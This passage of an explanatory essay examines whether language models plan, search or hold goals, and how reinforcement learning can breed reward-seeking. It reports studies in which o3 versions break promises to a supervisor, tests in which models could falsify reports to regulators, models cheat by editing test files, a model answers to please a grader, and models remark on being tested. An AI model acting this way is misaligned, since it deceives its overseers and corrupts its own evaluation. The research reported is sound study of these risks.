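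They also tested whether the earlier words in the second line lead towards the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model complete what remained. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with one billion parameters.

In most of these models, though, the intervention worked well only on the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so changing its representation is much like changing the word itself. A model that looks back at that word only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way. An effect at the line break is better evidence of a separate plan, but Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

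Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a model may not use information about a future word even when a probe can read it from the model's activations. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced these activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 63 per cent of its completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did, so they don't seem to use the rhyme information at the line break.

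Small models seem to choose their rhymes late. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he activated a feature for "around" at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the next line began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but its rhyme did not shift to the intended rhyme group. Replacing all of the model's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Claude result applies, not refuting it.

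### Does the rest of the line prepare for the rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation of a future word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it to fit. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with sentences like the one about the accountant.

When the correct article was "an", the largest model chose it more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers removed the features for the coming noun, "an" became less likely. In cases where a model had failed, multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, but amplifying random features didn't help. These results meet both of their conditions, though the plan reaches only one word ahead.

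In couplets, the models mostly met only the first condition. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 60 per cent of couplets they normally rhyme correctly. But the wording of the second line didn't seem to help. Hanna and Ameisen kept the altered features in place and gave the models a second line with its last word removed. The models reached the new rhyme equally often whether that line was the original or the one they had written for the new rhyme.

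The models' internal features suggest a reason. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end direct attention back to the first line, where the model picks up the rhyme. In a minority of couplets, the largest models also had features for a specific word slightly earlier, such as "night" before they wrote "in the night".

Maar and colleagues used a different test, which may explain why their result appears to conflict with this one. They removed the first line, so only the wording of the second line could point to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the altered features, which could supply the rhyme without the wording. Both results could be right if the models use the wording to make the rhyme somewhat easier to reach but can also rhyme without this preparation.

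### Looking ahead in chess

Chess offers a clearer test of planning, because researchers know which future moves matter. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero with the engine's search program switched off. The network has 109 million parameters. It takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move in one forward pass. It learned from chess games rather than text, by predicting the results of searches that an earlier version of the engine had run.

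In one chess puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 to deliver checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one doesn't. They changed each board slightly, in a way that strongly affected the network's preferred move, then copied activations from the changed board into the run on the original board, one square at a time.

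Doing this at the tenth layer for the square of the player's second move, such as h4, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55. The researchers also found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the square of the second move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained network.

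These experiments followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Diogo Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence. Considering several sequences is closer to search, but to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network would also have to score the alternatives and use the scores to choose.

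The network's final choice doesn't always follow its look-ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output didn't. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. Later layers then shifted towards safer moves, often rejecting a winning sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the influence of the opponent's threats in a late layer, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

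The network can also estimate the chance of winning from a position. When the researchers gave it the positions after the correct move and after its own choice, it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97 per cent of these puzzles. A search that scored each move with this estimate would therefore nearly always have ranked the correct move above the network's choice. At least in these puzzles, the single forward pass evidently combines look-ahead with general preferences about how to play, rather than carrying out such a search.

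### Gradient descent in a forward pass

In two 2023 papers, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* and *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that a transformer can use gradient descent to fit a small model to the examples in its prompt. The small model exists only in the transformer's activations.

Suppose the prompt gives pairs of inputs x_i and answers y_i, followed by a new input x_q. The small model predicts w·x, starting from w = 0, and its loss is ½ Σ (w·x_i − y_i)². One step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σ y_i x_i, so the prediction for the new input is

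η Σ y_i (x_i·x_q).

A simplified attention layer, without the usual rescaling of attention weights, can compute exactly this sum. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, the new input is 3 and η is 0.1, the sum is 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 3. The right answer is 6, so one step gets halfway there. Another layer could take a second step, which would give 4.5.

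Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial problems of this kind and found that a single trained layer behaved almost exactly like one step of gradient descent. The second paper extended the idea to networks that predict the next element of artificial sequences. Jenner and colleagues note that such work uses simple tasks and purpose-built models, for which a single simple algorithm is enough. These results therefore don't establish that a language model trained on text works this way.

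The formula can also be described more simply as a weighted sum of earlier answers. The layer never calculates the loss or tries alternative values of w. On Demski's continuum, it is closer to calculus than to brute-force search. Transformers can also learn quite different procedures on other kinds of data, such as the close approximation to context-tree weighting that Zhou and colleagues found. If a network does run gradient descent internally, the objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, which helps the network predict the next token and gives it no aim beyond the prompt.

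### Rhymes from stored text

None of these rhyme experiments included a count-based predictor. Given the first line of a famous couplet, infini-gram would probably find the poem in its corpus and print the second line. That line would rhyme, and its words would lead up to the rhyme, because the poet planned it that way.

Infini-gram could even pass the test in which Maar and colleagues removed the first line. If the rest of the second line occurs only in that poem, the longest match still leads to the original last word. A line that prepares for its rhyme is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the couplet is new. For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen had a language model write their first lines. On a new line, infini-gram would match the last few words to some unrelated passage and rhyme only by chance.

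The interventions separate the two kinds of predictor more clearly. Between the line break and the rhyme, infini-gram has no representation of "rabbit" that researchers could replace with "green". To change the rhyme, they would have to change the prompt or the stored poems. A programmer could give PAQ8 a context that records the sound at the end of the previous line, and researchers could then alter that context, but it would be a hand-written variable, like bracket depth.

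### A future word, a search and a lasting goal

"Planning" can mean representing a future word, searching through options or pursuing a lasting goal. The rhyme experiments show that some transformers represent a future word and use it, but this doesn't require a search. A network could go straight from "grab it" to "rabbit" by association, then use "rabbit" to predict the words in between.

To show that a model searches internally, researchers would have to find several candidates, a score for each, and a choice that changes when the scores change. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active together, and suppressing one led the model to end the line with the other. But both could be active because both are likely endings, and Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model compares the lines each would lead to. Finding a search in the whole system isn't enough either,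 because a program outside the model may be doing it, as in the beam search around gzip. No experiment here shows a language model choosing its words by such an internal search.

A lasting objective would have to guide choices in many unrelated contexts, including ones where the prompt doesn't call for it. None of the rhyme experiments tests for this. The "rabbit" features matter for one line, and the next couplet needs a different word. Researchers could test for a lasting objective by looking for an internal variable that affects choices across such contexts, then altering it and checking whether all those choices shift towards the same outcome.

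The chess network's caution has some of these features. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats in the same way across 10,000 ordinary puzzles made the network solve 519 more and fail 129 it had solved before. One internal change therefore affected decisions in many different positions. But a general tendency to choose safe moves may be only a habit, and all the positions come from chess.

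The incentive argument gives no reason to expect a language model trained only on fixed text to have a lasting goal about the effects of its output. Reinforcement learning scores what the model writes, so once it begins, the model's output affects how training changes it.

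## Reward-seeking after reinforcement learning

Most language models in use today have had more than prediction training. Developers start with a base model, usually train it on example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be another neural network or an ordinary program, such as one that runs tests on code. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call reinforcement learning a standard stage and note that its use of computation is growing rapidly.

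### From log loss to reward

Prediction training looks for weights that minimise the log loss on a fixed text,

−Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)).

Reinforcement learning looks for weights that maximise the expected reward,

Σ_y p(y | q) r(q, y).

Here q is a prompt, the sum runs over every answer y that the model could write, and r(q, y) is the grader's score.

When a writer is equally likely to continue a text in either of two ways, a network minimizes log loss by giving each continuation a probability of ½. But if a grader gives one point for the first continuation and none for the second, the expected reward equals the probability of the first, so training pushes that probability towards 1. The resulting network would compress this writer's text very badly, because half the time the writer picks the continuation to which the network gives almost no probability.

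Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible answers, so training relies on samples. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct and earn one point each, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one a weight of −0.25. Apart from these weights, the update is the same as a step of prediction training on the model's own answers.

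A grader could even reward a model for making its own text easier to predict, which pretraining on fixed text never does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A high score doesn't show how a model earned it. The model may do what its developers intend, or it may have picked up a habit that happens to raise its score, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped. It may also work out what the grader rewards and supply it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this last tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for deception and similar risks. A longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the details.

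Some models discuss their graders in the reasoning they write before answering. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But written reasoning doesn't always reveal reward-seeking. On tests designed to elicit it, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned a grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Testing for reward-seeking by stating the grader's preference in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever it expects the testers to approve of.

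Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further with the ordinary next-token loss. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds and had a language model expand them into thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. For example, one copy of o3 might train on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer the longer for-loops, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what users preferred, never how AI models behave, because a model could have imitated the described behavior.

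The measure is the difference between the two copies:

rate of comprehensions (grader wants them, users don't) − rate of comprehensions (users want them, grader doesn't).

A positive value means that the model tends to follow the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early experiments, the documents gave only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted comprehensions after learning that EU law required them, because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might copy the grader's taste because it assumes that users share it.

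The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. It involved three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. Combining the three choices with six pairs of parties and two directions gave 36 fine-tuned copies of each version. The researchers tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

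Later versions followed the grader more, whether it was paired against the users, the leadership or the EU law. The gap changed comparatively little in the three pairs without the grader. If later versions had just become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less consistent on some other tasks, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

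Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that the task required. The documents either described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, or swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises when the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
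|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it trained on any of these documents, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises, even though they also said the leadership wanted the task finished. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

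To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training and the original model's bias. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained until the models cheated by editing the test files. For list comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

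This comes close to a test for a lasting objective, because one change inside the model shifted its choices on many tasks towards whatever the grader was supposed to favour. But most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the method can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least roughly as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

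### How a trait spreads

Nobody set out to make o3 follow its grader's wishes over its developers'. Soubki and colleagues describe how training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't target. Let s be a score for the trait in a given output, T its average over the model's outputs, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies an output's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The second term covers changes in an output's score, and it is zero for any trait that depends only on the text. Only the covariance then remains, so a trait spreads if the outputs that have it gain more probability than the others. Biologists use the same formula, the Price equation, to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection.

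Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader, and 70 per cent of these pass the tests, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. Half of all answers then pass. If a training step multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1.1 and every failing one by 0.9, the share that reasons about the grader rises from 20 to 20.8 per cent, even though the grader does not evaluate the reasoning.

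Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with another person's suggestion, and earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests after training. The formula closely matched the measured change.

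That match is more a check on the bookkeeping than a prediction, because the equation follows from the definitions and computing ω requires the model's probabilities after the step as well as before it. Following suggestions could also earn reward itself, rather than just harmlessly accompanying good answers. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic can earn more reward by following suggestions that are right half the time.

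Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, separately attempts to measure the pressures that make traits more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes these pressures quantitatively so that researchers can compare and test arguments that are still mostly qualitative. Van der Weij et al. verified the framework on more than one reinforcement learning pipeline.

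The toy model in *Physics of RL* predicts that reinforcement learning on more diverse tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking comes to dominate if the tasks are diverse enough, however rare it is at the start.

Simple arithmetic makes the prediction plausible. Suppose training has 10,000 steps, each of which multiplies the weight of any strategy it reinforces by 1.001. Each environment has its own useful habit, and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards starts with a thousandth of a habit's weight. With one environment, every step reinforces both, so the ratio stays at one to a thousand. With 100 environments, only 100 steps reinforce each habit, which grows by about 11 per cent. All 10,000 steps still reinforce the general strategy, which grows almost 22,000-fold and finishes with about twenty times the weight of any habit.

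A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* adds the condition that an update in one environment must carry over to others. The reader also suggests that reasoning about reward may become more common even if it is ineffective at first, because it helps a model discover what earns reward.

The arithmetic above omits an opposing effect. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a strategy it already uses often has more chances to be reinforced. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue that a model's state before reinforcement learning deserves attention. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction about variety, because it followed one run over time. A direct test would change only the number of environments and keep the number of steps constant.

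### Before and after reinforcement learning

All four versions of o3 came from within the reinforcement learning run, so the experiment included no base model. The open model OLMo 3 allows a fuller comparison because its developers published versions from every stage of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model's outputs mention that it may be in a test. The rate was about 1 per cent during pretraining. It rose substantially with training on example answers, collapsed after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate.

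These figures don't fully separate the effects of prediction and reward. Training on example answers normally uses the same log loss as pretraining, so part of the increase came from learning to predict a different kind of text. Remarking on a test isn't itself a goal, although a model needs something like it to adjust its behaviour to a grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the contrastive-beliefs experiment on versions of OLMo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the reward-seeking effect. OLMo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce it. The method could also be at fault. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret. For now, the evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary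 reinforcement learning comes from one run of one model.

Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from inside another model, Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's report on that model, linear probes showed that it represents environments differently depending on how easily it could cheat in them, and this difference grew over training. Pushing the activations away from the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The probes and the intervention both suggest that the model represents the grader and uses that representation.

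### Selecting characters or creating objectives

On one view, reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours the model already learned in pretraining. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Echo Chamber* that it amplifies such behaviours. If a base model can simulate many characters, as the simulator view holds, training may only make some of them more likely to appear. Human text includes plenty of writing meant to please an examiner, and a reward-seeking model might be simulating someone who writes that way. The coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this view fairly well, since the trained assistant's preferences affected even the text it wrote for the user.

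*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes training on example answers as changing the weight of the different characters a model contains. If the model contains a rude Larry and a helpful Bob, polite examples shift weight from Larry to Bob without erasing Larry. The essay cautions that reinforcement learning may not work the same way. Example answers show the model which character to imitate, but a grader rewards any method that works, including one that none of the characters would have used.

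The other view is that reinforcement learning can create an objective that no character in the training text had, and that need not resemble a person's. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions, such as "if the trash detector fires, grab the trash". Training can strengthen such a pattern in many contexts until it works like a goal.

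A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the claim that training only selects among behaviours the model already had is trivially true if taken literally. It matters more whether a behaviour was common enough for training to find. Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic run used 12,800 sampled answers, so a behaviour that appears once in a million answers would have had about a 1 per cent chance of turning up at all. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that reward can reinforce only the motives a model tries out, where motives are the internal features the model uses to simulate characters.

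Selection can still produce new behavior if it works in small steps. Each update changes weights that many outputs share, so it also raises the probability of answers that nobody has sampled, and the next round can build on them. To decide between the two views for reward-seeking, researchers could run the contrastive-beliefs test on a base model prompted to play an eager student. If the prompted model followed the grader as strongly and on as many tasks as late o3, selection would be enough to explain the result. A large difference would suggest that training had built something more.

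### A table of counts with a grader

PAQ8, infini-gram and context-tree weighting have no reinforcement learning stage, so their lack of goals has no bearing on models that do. An n-gram model could be given such a stage by sampling text from it, scoring the text, and increasing the counts that produced high-scoring samples. The model would get better at whatever the grader rewarded. But each count affects only its own context, so nothing learned in one environment would help in another, and training on varied environments would not favour a general strategy.

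The contrastive documents would have almost no effect on such a table. They would add counts for sentences about graders and users, but a few words of Python code would still lead to the same continuation in both copies.

Once its context trees predicted the new rewards, MC-AIXI-CTW would follow the grader almost perfectly, but only because its programmers had written a search for reward around the predictor. In o3, by contrast, the tendency to seek reward grew during training, and the network's weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.
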